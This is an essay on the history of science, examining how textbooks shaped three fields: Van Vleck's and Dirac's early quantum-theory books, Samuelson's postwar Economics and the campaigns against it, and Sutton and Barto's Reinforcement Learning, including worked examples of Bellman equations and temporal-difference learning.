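Van Vleck's *Quantum Principles and Line Spectra* began as a review article for the National Research Council, an American scientific body. One reader of an early draft sent him 33 typed pages of suggestions, and the article grew into a book of about 300 pages. He added thirteen manuscript pages on the latest work, including Heisenberg's, while correcting the proofs in February 1926. He liked to say that the book "in a sense was obsolete by the time it was off the press".

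He built most of it around Bohr's correspondence principle, which says that quantum results should approach classical ones for large orbits. In classical physics, an electron circling a nucleus gives off light at the frequency of its orbit. In Bohr's hydrogen atom, the electron goes round 2N times a second in the first orbit and N/4 times in the second, but a jump between them produces light at 3N/4. For the 100th and 101st orbits, however, the electron's frequencies are 2.00 and 1.94 millionths of N, and the light's frequency is 1.97 millionths. Physicists used this agreement to guess new formulas by taking a classical formula, replacing the orbital frequencies with those of the jumps, and hoping that the result would also hold for small orbits.

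Hans Kramers used the method in 1924 to recover a result that the old quantum theory had lost. Glass usually bends light of higher frequency more strongly, but the pattern reverses near the frequencies that a material absorbs. Classical physicists had explained this, while theories based on Bohr's atom wrongly put the reversal near the frequencies of the orbits. Historians use the term *Kuhn loss* for a success of an older theory that its replacement at first fails to reproduce.

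Another Kuhn loss involved gases such as hydrogen chloride, whose molecules are positive at one end and negative at the other. An electric field tends to line them up, and each molecule contributes Cμ²/kT to the gas's response, where μ measures the separation of charge, T is the temperature, k is a constant and C is a number calculated from theory. In classical physics C is 1/3, because the molecules point equally in all directions and so the three dimensions count equally. In the old quantum theory the molecules could point only at certain angles to the field, so the dimensions no longer counted equally. Pauli calculated C as 1.54 in 1921, which cut the estimated μ of hydrogen chloride to less than half. A few years later Linus Pauling used a different quantum rule and got 4.57. In 1926 four papers using the new quantum mechanics restored the value of 1/3.

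Van Vleck discussed the first loss prominently in his 1926 book, since Kramers had recovered it by the method Van Vleck was promoting. He did not mention the second, although he had touched on Pauli's paper in a student essay. This is roughly what Kuhn would have predicted. But in his 1932 book on how materials respond to electric and magnetic fields, Van Vleck spent a chapter on the failures of the old quantum theory. By then the new theory had fixed those failures, which made them a good argument for it.

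Even that chapter was a little misleading, because Van Vleck left out that no experiment in the early 1920s could have shown that Pauli was wrong. One physicist tried in 1924 and could not decide between the two values. Late in life Van Vleck began a new edition and cut the chapter to four typed pages. Midwinter and Janssen therefore suggest a weaker version of Kuhn's claim, in which the history disappears gradually over a textbook's successive editions.

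### What survived 1925

In 1930–31 Van Vleck was still using his supposedly obsolete book as the main reference for almost two-thirds of the first semester of his quantum mechanics course at Wisconsin. He could do so because much of the mathematics of the old quantum theory carried over to the new one. Physicists had calculated how a field disturbs an electron's orbit using the same techniques astronomers use to calculate how one planet slightly disturbs another's. Born, Heisenberg and Jordan adapted these techniques to the new theory in 1926. Heisenberg had also kept the equations of classical mechanics but replaced the quantities in them, so that an electron's position became a table of numbers, one for each pair of states.

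Some of the results survived too. Kramers's formula carried over unchanged. Sommerfeld had used elliptical orbits and Einstein's relativity to derive a formula that explained why hydrogen's lines are groups of very close ones, and in 1928 Paul Dirac's relativistic theory of the electron gave the same formula without the ellipses. The measured spectra were as useful as before, and helium was still a good problem, which the new theory could solve. Physicists gave up the orbits and the explanations that depended on an electron following a definite path.

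The calculations that Van Vleck taught are awkward for Kuhn's view that students absorb a paradigm through its solved problems. They fit Kuhn's definition of an exemplar, yet physicists kept using them as they moved from classical physics to the old quantum theory and then to quantum mechanics. An author could therefore teach much of lasting value while the foundations were still in doubt. Born suspected in 1924 that the electron orbits would have to be abandoned, but he could not yet say what would replace them.

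### Two courses at Cambridge

Authors still disagreed about how to present the subject after 1925. George Birtwistle taught quantum theory at Cambridge but did no research in it. His *The Quantum Theory of the Atom* (1926) covered the old theory and was out of date almost at once. He followed it with *The New Quantum Mechanics* in 1928. Badino and Navarro describe his teaching as conservative. He fitted the new physics into older frameworks and taught material that physicists already broadly accepted rather than open questions. Few physicists remember either book today.

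Dirac was teaching at Cambridge at the same time, and published *The Principles of Quantum Mechanics* in 1930. He took the general laws of the new theory as settled, though combining it with relativity remained an open problem, and built the subject from an abstract account of states and measurable quantities. The book is still in print. Later editions used the now-standard notation that Dirac introduced in a 1939 paper. Van Vleck used his own symbols in 1932 but changed to Dirac's when he began his revision. Another author could have chosen different symbols, so the spread of Dirac's notation is a sign of his influence, though some of the credit may belong to the 1939 paper rather than the book.

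Kaiser (2013), in *Epilogue*, points out that Birtwistle and Dirac wrote very different books, even though they often taught their courses in the same semester. He doubts that early quantum theory had a clear path for textbooks to reveal, although historians have often treated textbooks as if they showed the path of a science without affecting it. Physicists worked with many competing approaches until about 1930 and with fewer afterwards, and Kaiser asks whether textbooks helped cause this narrowing.

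The case studies are inconclusive about how much influence textbooks had. Physicists dropped electron orbits because of research papers, some of which solved old problems within months. The first textbooks of quantum mechanics came later, so they cannot have caused the change. They may have influenced which form of the theory students learned, but Born and Jordan's failure shows that even eminent authors could not dictate this.

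The historians in the collection worked from prefaces, letters, reviews and successive editions. These sources are good evidence of what an author chose to include and why, and they show that people wrote quantum textbooks well before the theory was settled. They contain much less about what readers did afterwards. To answer Kaiser's question, a historian could compare the later research of students who learned from Birtwistle with that of students who learned from Dirac, if enough students took only one of the two courses.

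## Samuelson's Economics and the postwar introductory course

In 1947 and 1948, two American publishers brought out introductory economics textbooks that taught the same new theory. Lorie Tarshis's *The Elements of Economics* came first and sold well for about a year. Paul Samuelson's *Economics* followed, and American colleges used it more than any other introductory text for most of the next three decades. Because the books had so much in common, comparing them helps separate what Samuelson added from what economists already believed.

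The theory came from John Maynard Keynes, who published his *General Theory* in 1936, during the Great Depression. Most economists before him had accepted Say's law, which holds that producing goods generates enough income to buy them, so an economy can't suffer for long from too little spending. Keynes argued that total spending can stay too low to employ everyone who wants work, and that the government can then make up the difference. In *Credo of a Lucky Textbook Author*, Samuelson (1997) recalled that the best-selling textbooks still taught Say's law after 5,000 American banks had failed.

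After the war the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made its 800 third-year engineering students take a year of economics, and they hated it. Ralph Freeman, who headed the economics department, asked Samuelson to write a textbook they would like and told him to leave out whatever he wished. Samuelson was 30 and known for mathematical theory. He expected the book to take half a year, but it took three years. Tarshis, a Canadian, had attended Keynes's lectures at Cambridge while Keynes was working out the *General Theory*. He began his own textbook before the war and finished it at Stanford.

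In *The eleven principles of economics*, Elzinga compared Samuelson's textbook with Tarshis's. Both explained how households divide extra income between spending and saving, why business investment is unstable, and how a change in investment leads to a larger change in national income. Samuelson had not seen Tarshis's book when he wrote his own, yet the two men chose nearly the same material, so much of it was probably already widely shared among Keynesian economists.

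### The campaigns against Tarshis and Samuelson

People outside the economics profession called Tarshis a "Keynesian-Marxist" and tried to get his textbook out of the colleges. They included Benjamin Namm, who owned a Brooklyn department store, and the novelist Rose Wilder Lane. Trustees and alumni committees took up the complaints, and professors had to defend the books they had assigned. Samuelson thought the attacks almost killed Tarshis's book. *The "Textbook Controversy"*, a paper on the episode, calls the campaign against it political suppression.

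Criticism of Samuelson's *Economics* began before the book was published. Giraud (2011), in *The Political Economy of Textbook Writing*, draws on letters in Samuelson's papers to describe it. A committee that reviewed the economics department for MIT's board of trustees obtained a copy of the mimeographed draft that MIT students were using. In July 1947 its chairman, Walter Beadle, an executive at the chemical company DuPont, sent Freeman a list of passages he thought too favourable to government. Another member told Karl Compton, MIT's president, that Samuelson was "socially-minded if not strictly communistic".

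Samuelson thanked Beadle and said that he could reword six of ten passages and had already changed three others. None of the passages Beadle quoted appeared in the published book. Beadle replied that these changes were not enough, and began to question whether the people running the department were competent. Compton then warned him that if the trustees went beyond advice and criticism there would be "wholesale resignations" among the staff. Fifty years later Samuelson remembered Compton himself threatening to resign.

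The complaints grew louder after publication and peaked in 1951, when William Buckley quoted the book in *God and Man at Yale*. MIT and the publisher, McGraw-Hill, responded with a 1952 companion volume of readings that ranged from the *Communist Manifesto* to an extract from Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*. MIT's president could now tell angry businessmen that students were hearing every side. By 1961 even Beadle thought that Samuelson had made "real improvements from a business standpoint" in each edition.

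Samuelson thought his book survived, while Tarshis's faltered, because of its tone. He had said when Keynes's theory applied and when the older theory did, so carefully that critics complained he wrote as if he had a lawyer at his elbow. A reviewer in the profession's main American journal called his position "middle-of-the-road". But Samuelson had also heard the objections while he could still revise, whereas Tarshis's book was already in print. Samuelson also had a university president who defended him and, from December 1947, the first medal that the American Economic Association gave to an outstanding young economist.

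Elzinga emphasises that Samuelson benefited from coming second and that he offered teachers twelve graphs of the new theory where Tarshis offered six. In Elzinga's phrase, he "out-Keynesianized Tarshis", which makes it hard to argue that Tarshis suffered simply for teaching Keynes. However, the businessmen probably did not judge the books by their graphs. Beadle's superior, Lammot du Pont, described Tarshis's book as "an aggravated example" of what Samuelson had done more mildly.

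With only two books to compare, nobody can say how much each of these advantages mattered, but the order of events suggests that early adoption protected Samuelson's book. By August 1948 McGraw-Hill had printed 45,000 copies, and Yale, Princeton, Harvard and Columbia were using it. After that, critics who wanted it dropped had to persuade dozens of departments to change a course they were already teaching.

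### The Keynesian cross

One of Samuelson's graphs was his own invention, and teachers came to call it the *Keynesian cross*. Suppose that households spend 100 billion dollars a year whatever their income, plus 80 cents of every dollar they earn, and that businesses invest 100 billion. If Y is national income in billions, consumption is 100 + 0.8Y and total spending is 200 + 0.8Y. One person's spending is another's income, so the economy settles where the two are equal:

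Y = 200 + 0.8Y

This gives 0.2Y = 200, so Y is 1,000. Households consume 900 and save 100, which is exactly what businesses invest.

Samuelson drew a graph with income along the bottom and spending up the side. A line at 45 degrees marks every point where the two are equal, and a flatter line shows what people spend at each income. The lines cross at 1,000. If income were 800, people would spend 840, so shops would run down their stocks and order more, and firms would hire. At 1,200, people would spend 1,160, leaving goods worth 40 unsold, and firms would cut back.

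If businesses invest 20 more, the equation becomes 0.2Y = 220, and income rises by 100 to 1,100. The people who receive the 20 spend 16 of it, the people who receive the 16 spend 12.8, and so on. The rounds add up to 20/(1 − 0.8), or 100. Income rises by five times the added investment, and Keynesians called this ratio the *multiplier*.

A student can use the same equation to study unemployment. If full employment requires an income of 1,200, nothing in the graph moves the economy there from 1,000. The government can close the gap by spending 40, because 0.2Y = 240 gives Y = 1,200. The student can also see how thrift can backfire. If households at the original income of 1,000 try to save more by spending 20 less at every level of income, income falls to 900 and they still save only 100.

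Teachers could set exercises on all this and mark them. A student who thought government deficits were immoral would still get 1,000 as the answer, and could object only to the assumptions. There was plenty to object to, since the simple version keeps prices fixed and assumes that investment doesn't respond when households save more. In 1948 Samuelson defended leaving out interest rates because the government was then holding them down. Still, a class drilled on the Keynesian cross would have spent weeks calculating with those assumptions before anyone asked whether they were true.

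Samuelson also changed the order of the course. He began with national income and employment, and students didn't reach the theory of supply and demand until page 447 of 622. In his preface, he argued that economists shouldn't withhold the interesting problems from beginners, since beginners in physics now expected to hear about atomic energy instead of getting stuck on falling bodies.

### Making Keynes compatible with his predecessors

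In the third edition (1955), Samuelson called his combination of Keynes and the older theory the *neoclassical synthesis*. He claimed that solving unemployment with Keynes's tools would "bring back into relevance the classical verities". On this view, once the government keeps total spending high enough to employ everyone, the older theory of prices and markets works again, and students should learn both.

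In the example above, suppose the government raises taxes until households spend 20 less at every level of national income, while the central bank lowers interest rates until businesses invest 20 more. Consumption is now 80 + 0.8Y, and investment in machines and factories has risen from 100 to 120, so income is still 1,000. Spending less on consumption has paid for the extra investment, as the older economists said it would, because the central bank made sure that businesses used the savings.

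James Tobin, another leading American Keynesian, thought the neoclassical synthesis was one of Samuelson's greatest contributions, according to Econlib. Joan Robinson, who had worked with Keynes at Cambridge, saw it as surrender to the enemy. Samuelson later dropped the phrase from the book. He wrote that it sounded complacent, as if economics were an exact science, and he worried that governments aiming for full employment might get inflation while many people were still out of work.

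Later editions included a family tree of economics that began with Adam Smith and David Ricardo. One branch led through Karl Marx to the communist countries, while the main line led through the neoclassical economists of the late nineteenth century and Keynes to the mainstream economics of the day. Keynes had presented the *General Theory* as an attack on the tradition he was trained in, but the tree showed him as its heir. Kuhn expected textbooks to smooth over history in this way.

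### Sales, revisions and imitators

The first edition of Samuelson's *Economics* sold more than 100,000 copies. Annual sales peaked at 182,422 in 1967, according to *The Contestable Marketplace of Ideas* (Giraud, 2017), and the book was translated into more than 30 languages. In the United States, department heads and instructors usually chose the textbook, so a large share of its readers had no say in which economics they learned.

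Samuelson revised the book every three years, with two exceptions. Such regular revision was almost unknown for a textbook when he started. The revisions kept the statistics and policy debates current. By the mid-1970s they were also useful because each new edition made old copies harder to resell. McGraw-Hill's travelling salesmen collected reports from instructors all over the country, often chapter by chapter, and Samuelson's editors used these reports to plan the next edition. An instructor who disliked a chapter could therefore complain and wait for the next edition instead of switching to another textbook.

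The biggest rival to Samuelson's textbook, Campbell McConnell's *Economics* (1960), was also published by McGraw-Hill. It was slightly simpler but had much the same content, and Giraud thinks McGraw-Hill wanted it partly to fill the gap when Samuelson's figures were getting old. A 1969 study found that about three-quarters of American institutions used one of the two books.

Elzinga reports that competing textbooks copied the pattern: they came to include Keynesian theory, put it ahead of supply and demand, and follow the three-year cycle. Giraud (2018), in *Textbooks in the historiography of recent economics*, quotes the economist David Colander as saying that Samuelson's book was the template for almost every major introductory text until 2010. The spread of the chapter order may be weaker evidence of the book's influence than it looks, because the choice was not entirely arbitrary. Many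 teachers who had lived through the Depression already wanted to begin with unemployment, and might have asked the next author for the same order if Samuelson had not provided it.

Richard Lipsey had written a successful British textbook because he was dissatisfied with Samuelson's. When he prepared an American version in the 1960s, he came under "enormous US market pressure" to teach theory as something closer to revealed truth. He said the process felt like helping to dismember his own baby.

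Robinson tried to displace Samuelson's textbook altogether with *An Introduction to Modern Economics*, which she and John Eatwell published in 1973. McGraw-Hill, which also published Samuelson, refused to release the book in the United States because it thought American undergraduates could not use it. The historians J. E. King and Alex Millmow, whose account Giraud summarises, point out that neither author had taught an introductory class and that Robinson rejected most of the advice she received. The failure suggests that, by 1973, an author needed to know how the standard course worked even to compete with it, but it doesn't prove that the market excluded dissenters.

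### Inflation, monetarists and radicals

In the simple cross, an economy has either too little spending, which causes unemployment, or too much, which pushes up prices. In 1975 the United States had both high unemployment, averaging 8.5%, and inflation of about 9%, a combination economists called *stagflation*. Meanwhile Milton Friedman and other *monetarists* were arguing that changes in the quantity of money, far more than government budgets, determine total spending and inflation.

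Samuelson brought the dispute into the book, and later editions gave monetary policy an increasingly large role. By 1995 he and his co-author William Nordhaus told students that fiscal policy was no longer a major tool for stabilising the American economy. But Samuelson did not accept that Friedman had won. He wrote that Keynesians lost esteem after 1965, but not as the "Kuhnian consequence of a better paradigm", since monetarists couldn't explain stagflation either. He thought events had discredited both schools, and the book changed along with those events.

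Radical economists attacked Samuelson from the left at about the same time, arguing that mainstream economists ignored class, power and the distribution of income. One newspaper estimated that they made up only 5% of the profession, but Samuelson asked McGraw-Hill to have them review his eighth edition. One of them, James Weaver, refused, saying that the book was excellent within Samuelson's paradigm but a complete failure as an explanation of human behaviour. Samuelson added a chapter on Marx to the ninth edition (1973), and a radical reviewer mocked him for including every issue "fashionable at cocktail parties" while remaining an apologist for the status quo. Students could learn from the revisions that mainstream economics had opponents, but the revisions did not win those opponents over.

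The best-known critic on the other side was Mark Skousen, a libertarian economist. In *The Perseverance of Paul Samuelson's Economics*, Skousen (1997) argued that the early editions were biased against saving and in favour of government, and noted that the middle editions gave chapters to China and the Soviet Union but not to West Germany or Japan. He thought Samuelson had been retreating from Keynes ever since, and wrote elsewhere that one could hope for "a total conversion to laissez faire" in the next edition.

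Samuelson replied that reading Skousen was like reading Jane Austen, whose characters never mention the Napoleonic Wars. He said a historian should judge each edition by what economists knew at the time. He admitted that he had sometimes been slow to drop old ideas, but denied being against saving. He pointed to his testimony to Congress from the 1950s onward, in which he and Tobin had urged budget surpluses and low interest rates to encourage investment.

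On saving, the synthesis supports Samuelson's account, because its tools lead to exactly that policy. But students read the textbook and not the testimony, and the lesson that thrift can make everyone poorer is easier to remember than the conditions attached to it. Samuelson himself mentions that the economist Martin Feldstein complained of learning the wrong lesson about thrift at Harvard, where beginners were assigned the 1955 edition. Skousen's other point, about the gradual retreat, is compatible with Samuelson's reply, because an author who follows his profession will abandon a doctrine about as fast as his colleagues do.

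### Soviet growth

Samuelson was much slower to correct his forecasts about the Soviet Union. In the 1961 edition he told students that Soviet output was about half of American output but growing faster, and could overtake it between 1984 and 1997. By 1980, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), he had moved the range to 2002–2012. He did not tell readers that the earlier forecasts had failed, and offered little explanation beyond remarks about bad weather.

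A forecast of this kind depends on compound growth. A country with half the output of another catches up in about 24 years if it grows by 6% a year and the other by 3%, or in about 36 years if the other grows by 4%. After 20 years, its output should be between 73% and 89% of the other's. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that American textbooks from 1960 to 1980 contained two incompatible claims, that the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one and that the ratio between the two stayed the same. McConnell put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963, reported faster Soviet growth through at least ten editions, and still put Soviet output at half the American level in 1990.

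Levy and Peart compared five textbook authors and found that sympathy with socialism did not explain who exaggerated Soviet growth. Samuelson, Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner were further left than McConnell and George Leland Bach, but Samuelson and McConnell exaggerated the most, while Tarshis and Heilbroner avoided the mistake. Levy and Peart blame a diagram, the *production possibilities frontier*, which shows the most that an economy can produce of one thing for each amount of another, such as guns and butter. Samuelson and McConnell placed the Soviet Union on the frontier, which assumes that it wasted nothing. If so, a country that invests more must grow faster. Tarshis and Heilbroner wrote more about how Soviet institutions worked, and were more tentative.

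The comparison is clever, but it covers only five authors. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, wants to add authors from the far right, and bets that ideology would then predict the forecasts better than method does. He notes elsewhere that an economist can use the diagram without being fooled. The economist Brad DeLong has defended the optimism as a reasonable application of the growth theory of the time, which Caplan disputes in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*. Specialists and government analysts also estimated that Soviet output was half the American level, so the textbook authors were repeating an expert view.

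None of this excuses the authors for not noticing that their forecasts kept failing. *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status* (Levy and Peart, 2006) suggests that when a field has only one model of something important, giving up the model looks like giving up the science, so its members are tempted to explain failures away. The revision cycle made this easier, because each edition replaced the last one in the shops and a student in 1980 had no reason to look up what Samuelson had written in 1961. As late as 1989 the book said that the Soviet economy proved "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive".

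### Comparing textbooks with research

In *What Students Learn in Economics 101* (2020), Samuel Bowles and Wendy Carlin examined how far introductory textbooks had drifted from what economists study. They applied *topic modelling*, in which a computer finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to 27,436 articles published in major economics journals between 1900 and 2014. One group might contain "strategy", "player" and "equilibrium", and a person would label it game theory. They then measured how much of each textbook's vocabulary each topic accounted for.

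They first compared Samuelson's 1948 edition with the 1930 edition of Richard Ely's *Outlines of Economics*, which had previously dominated the market. Ely and his co-authors gave more weight to business regulation, transport, farming and the gold standard, while Samuelson gave much more weight to two topics about total spending. The word counts therefore reflect the novelty that reviewers noticed in 1948.

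Bowles and Carlin compared mid-twentieth-century research with recent research and reported on VoxEU that hardly any topics carried over. Topics such as fluctuations in total spending and the elasticity of supply and demand had almost vanished from the journals. Strategic interaction, unequal information and statistical studies of data had replaced them. Yet all the current textbooks they examined, including Gregory Mankiw's popular one, still gave substantial space to the older topics. The share of analytical figures showing supply and demand had even risen, from a fifth in Samuelson's first edition to over a third in the 1998 edition.

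A gap between research and teaching isn't necessarily a fault. Physicists no longer publish papers on inclined planes, but students still need to learn about them, and economists may have stopped writing about elasticity because they agree on it. Word counts also can't show what an author treats as the normal case and what as an exception. Bowles and Carlin acknowledge this limit, and that framing is most of what they want to change. Both have an interest in the result because they worked on a rival textbook, *The Economy* (2017), produced by a group called CORE.

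CORE's textbook, *The Economy*, begins with a person making a choice, such as how many hours to work. It then moves to people whose choices affect one another, and to the rules and institutions that govern those choices. Firms set wages and prices with incomplete information about their workers and customers. The competitive market in which nobody can influence the price, where most courses start, appears in chapter 8 as a special case. The book also devotes more space than its rivals to innovation, economic history and politics.

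Stone Center's *Samuel Bowles’ Revolutionary Contributions to Economic Education* explains that CORE gives the book away online in several languages. Neither price nor the second-hand market is therefore an obstacle to its adoption. Several hundred universities have used it, including University College London, where Carlin teaches. A report for McGraw-Hill listed only 215 institutions using Samuelson's book in its early years, but those institutions, all in one country, had made *Economics* their main introductory text, whereas a teacher can add a free chapter of CORE to a course built on another book. Rival publishers copied Samuelson's design within a few years but have not yet rebuilt their own books around CORE's.

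Mankiw has taken a more cautious approach to disagreement. In *Reflections of a Textbook Author* he says he is comfortable presenting some claims as the consensus of the profession, such as that rent control is a very inefficient way to help the poor. On disputed questions, such as the minimum wage, he tries to give both sides and keep his own view to himself, and he ends his textbook with six debates about economic policy. This approach records where economists agree and where they don't, whereas Bowles and Carlin want a textbook to lead, and take Samuelson in 1948 as their model.

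### Which economists did Samuelson persuade?

Samuelson did not have to persuade many young economists. Oxford University Press's *Paul A. Samuelson and the evolution of modern economics* describes how economists in Washington worked out during the war what governments could do about unemployment. By 1948, most economists of Samuelson's generation regarded his textbook as an account of what they already thought, so it did not cause their agreement. Samuelson told Compton in 1947 that his methods were those of "90 per cent of the active academic economists under the age of 50". He was defending himself and gave no source for the figure, but the warm reviews in the economics journals make it believable.

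Older economists were less convinced, and the book may have made them look out of date. But they were also retiring. Samuelson wrote that economics makes progress "funeral by funeral", and that turnover would have happened without his textbook.

Samuelson put his hopes in students. He liked to say that he didn't care who wrote a nation's laws if he could write its economics textbooks, and he repeated the remark in *An Interview with Paul A. Samuelson* (Barnett, 2004). Mankiw (2020) points out in *The Past and Future of Econ 101* that most economists start with the introductory course and that many other students never take another economics course. Millions of Americans therefore heard about deficits and unemployment from Samuelson or an imitator, and had no older doctrine to unlearn.

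Students may not have remembered much of what they were taught. In 1964 Bach and Phillip Saunders gave a simple test of economic understanding to high-school social studies teachers. Those who had taken an introductory economics course did not do significantly better than those who hadn't. A later version of the test gave slightly better results. The teachers had used various textbooks, so the results don't show how well Samuelson's worked, but they are a reason not to assume that people believe, or even remember, what they read in a best-selling textbook.

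Samuelson's *Economics* probably had its greatest influence on which version of Keynes beginners learned. Tarshis would have taught them the multiplier and much the same advice about unemployment, but without the Keynesian cross diagram, which spread from Samuelson's book to its imitators and into classrooms. Future economists got more of their theory from graduate courses and research papers, some of them Samuelson's own, but most students went no further than the first course. They learned that Keynes had found a fault in total spending that a competent government could correct, after which markets could be left to work much as before. Few American undergraduates heard from Robinson, who thought Keynes had shown something more unsettling, that investment depends on guesses about a future nobody can know.

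## Sutton and Barto's Reinforcement Learning and the shape of its field

Samuelson wrote for an existing profession, whereas Richard Sutton says that he and Andrew Barto wrote their textbook to create a field. In Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025), he recalls that they had worked on reinforcement learning for a while when they decided, "let's write a book and make it a field."

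In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. It acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A chess program, for example, might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends.

In the preface to the first edition of *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Sutton and Barto already described "a large field, with hundreds of active researchers around the world". So the book did not create the field, but it may have settled which problem, methods and terms those researchers would share.

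### Three lines of work before 1998

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) trace the field to three lines of research. One began with psychologists who studied animals. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a given situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Some early computer scientists built machines on this principle. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes, one for each position. Each box held coloured beads for the possible moves, and Michie drew a bead at random to choose his move. After the game he added or removed beads in the boxes he had used, so that successful moves became more likely.

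By the 1970s, most researchers who studied learning machines were training them on correct examples rather than with rewards. The US Air Force still funded a project on learning from reward at the University of Massachusetts, where Sutton joined Barto in 1978. They had to produce little more than a report. In *A Rewarding Line of Work*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto says they "had the luxury of being able to be unfashionable".

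Meanwhile, engineers had been working on how best to control a system over time. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed *dynamic programming*, which finds the best decision now by first calculating how good each possible later situation is. It requires a complete description of the system, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. For decades few people connected it with learning. Sutton and Barto mainly blame the distance between the disciplines, but add that the simplest version calculates backwards from the end, whereas a learner must start at the beginning.

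The third line was *temporal-difference learning*, in which a program learns from the change between one prediction and the next. Arthur Samuel used a version of it in a draughts program in 1959, and Sutton turned it into a general method of prediction in 1988. The next year Chris Watkins fully combined it with dynamic programming. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls that Bellman had assumed complete knowledge of the system. Watkins asked what a small animal living inside the system could learn by exploring it one step at a time.

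In 1992 Gerald Tesauro produced the field's most impressive early result, a backgammon program called TD-Gammon. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many to store in a table, so Tesauro combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network that could generalise from positions it had trained on to similar ones. TD-Gammon played far better than any earlier program and eventually, according to Sutton and Barto, better than the best human players. It met Kuhn's two conditions for a paradigm, since it was striking enough to attract newcomers and left them plenty of open problems, such as working out when this combination would learn reliably.

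On this account, researchers had joined the three lines about nine years before the textbook appeared, which suggests it recorded a consolidation already under way. But Sutton and Barto wrote the account themselves, and Kuhn warned that textbook histories make the past seem to lead up to the present. They do this to some extent when they count all work on optimal control as reinforcement learning "in a sense", though they admit this feels a little unnatural. They also try much harder than Kuhn would have expected to credit forgotten predecessors. For example, they report that in 1981 they found a paper by Ian Witten that had anticipated their simplest temporal-difference rule by several years.

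### One problem for everyone

The first edition spends a full chapter on the reinforcement learning problem before it covers the main methods. Sutton and Barto wrote that the problem "defines the field", and that any method suited to solving it counts as reinforcement learning. A control engineer who calculated the answer and a psychologist's student whose program found it by trial and error could therefore belong to the same field, even if each thought little of the other's method.

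The mathematical form of the problem is the *Markov decision process*. An agent in some state chooses an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action.

One of the book's examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or recharge, and its reward is the number of cans it collects. The robot should care about later cans too, so the book defines the *discounted return*, which adds up all future rewards but counts later ones for less:

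G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If the discount γ is 0.9, a can collected now counts as 1, a can collected one step later as 0.9, and a can collected two steps later as 0.81.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose that the robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. A search finds four cans on average and leaves the battery high one time in three. The *value* of a state, v, is the average return the robot can expect from there. It must equal the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the robot ends up, a condition called the *Bellman equation*. Here this gives

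v(high) = 4 + 0.9 × [⅓ v(high) + ⅔ v(low)]

v(low) = 0.9 × v(high)

and the solution is 25 for a high battery and 22.5 for a low one.

The robot can use these values to look for a better policy. If people brought it two cans while it waited with a low battery, waiting once and then recharging would be worth 2 + 0.9 × 22.5, or 22.25. That is less than 22.5, so the robot should recharge at once. If they brought three cans, waiting would be worth 23.25, and the robot should change its policy.

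### Learning one guess from another

The robot could solve these equations only because it knew the probabilities. In temporal-difference learning, an agent that doesn't know them starts with guesses and corrects them as it goes. After each step, it changes its estimate V of the state it has just left:

V(old state) ← V(old state) + α × [R + γV(new state) − V(old state)]

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1, the discount is 0.9, and the agent's estimate of its current state's value is 2. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state with an estimated value of 3. This gives a new estimate for the first state of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, called the *target*. The old estimate was 1.7 below the target, and the agent corrects a tenth of that error, so its updated estimate is 2.17.

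The agent has corrected one guess using another, before learning the final outcome. Sutton and Barto use a small puzzle to explain why this can be sensible. A process with two states, A and B, is run eight times. In one run it starts in A, moves to B with no reward, and stops with no reward. In the other seven it starts in B and stops immediately, six times with a reward of 1 and once with none. B seems to be worth ¾, since six of the eight visits to it ended in a reward. The puzzle is to decide what A is worth.

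Averaging the returns that followed A gives 0, because A appeared only once and no reward followed. Temporal-difference learning, applied repeatedly to these eight runs until the estimates stop changing, gives ¾, because A led to B and B is worth ¾. The second answer should predict better if the process is Markov, meaning that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the process got there. The case for temporal-difference learning therefore depends partly on the formalism the book has just taught.

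Most of the exercises have answers that a class can check, as Kuhn's account of training requires. In one, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and shows no sign of improving. The student has to see that the robot gets 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand. In another, students devise three new tasks that fit the Markov decision process and are as different from each other as possible. This is practice in seeing unlike situations as alike, which Kuhn thought was the main thing students learn from solving problems.

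In the next exercise, Sutton and Barto ask whether the framework can usefully represent every goal-directed learning task, and whether there are clear exceptions. Researchers still disagree about this, so the exercise suggests that Sutton and Barto were not simply hiding the dispute.

### Why not Neuro-Dynamic Programming?

Two years before Sutton and Barto's first edition, Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, professors of electrical engineering at MIT, published *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. It covered Markov decision processes, temporal-difference learning, Watkins's Q-learning and neural networks in the language of control theory. Sutton and Barto's agent maximises reward, but Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis minimise cost, which is the same problem with the signs changed, and they call the value of a state its "cost to go".

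The engineers had at first found the new methods "ambitious, overly optimistic" and short on foundations. After three years of study they still thought this view was largely correct, but they had worked out much of the missing mathematics. Cybenko gave the book his highest recommendation in a 1998 review, *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, but said it would be hard to use for beginning graduate students, let alone undergraduates, because it had no problems section and too little introductory material.

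Sutton and Barto designed their book for a one-semester course. They assumed only elementary probability, avoided a theorem-and-proof format, and offered solution manuals to instructors. They recommended Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis as a more mathematical supplement. By 2005 anyone could read the first edition free online.

These differences probably explain most of why Sutton and Barto's book became standard in courses. The two books did not compete on equal terms, however, since Cybenko treated *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* as a monograph for researchers. Sutton and Barto also wrote from the perspective of artificial intelligence, where much of the later growth in students occurred, so a control theorist's book with equally good exercises might still not have become the standard.

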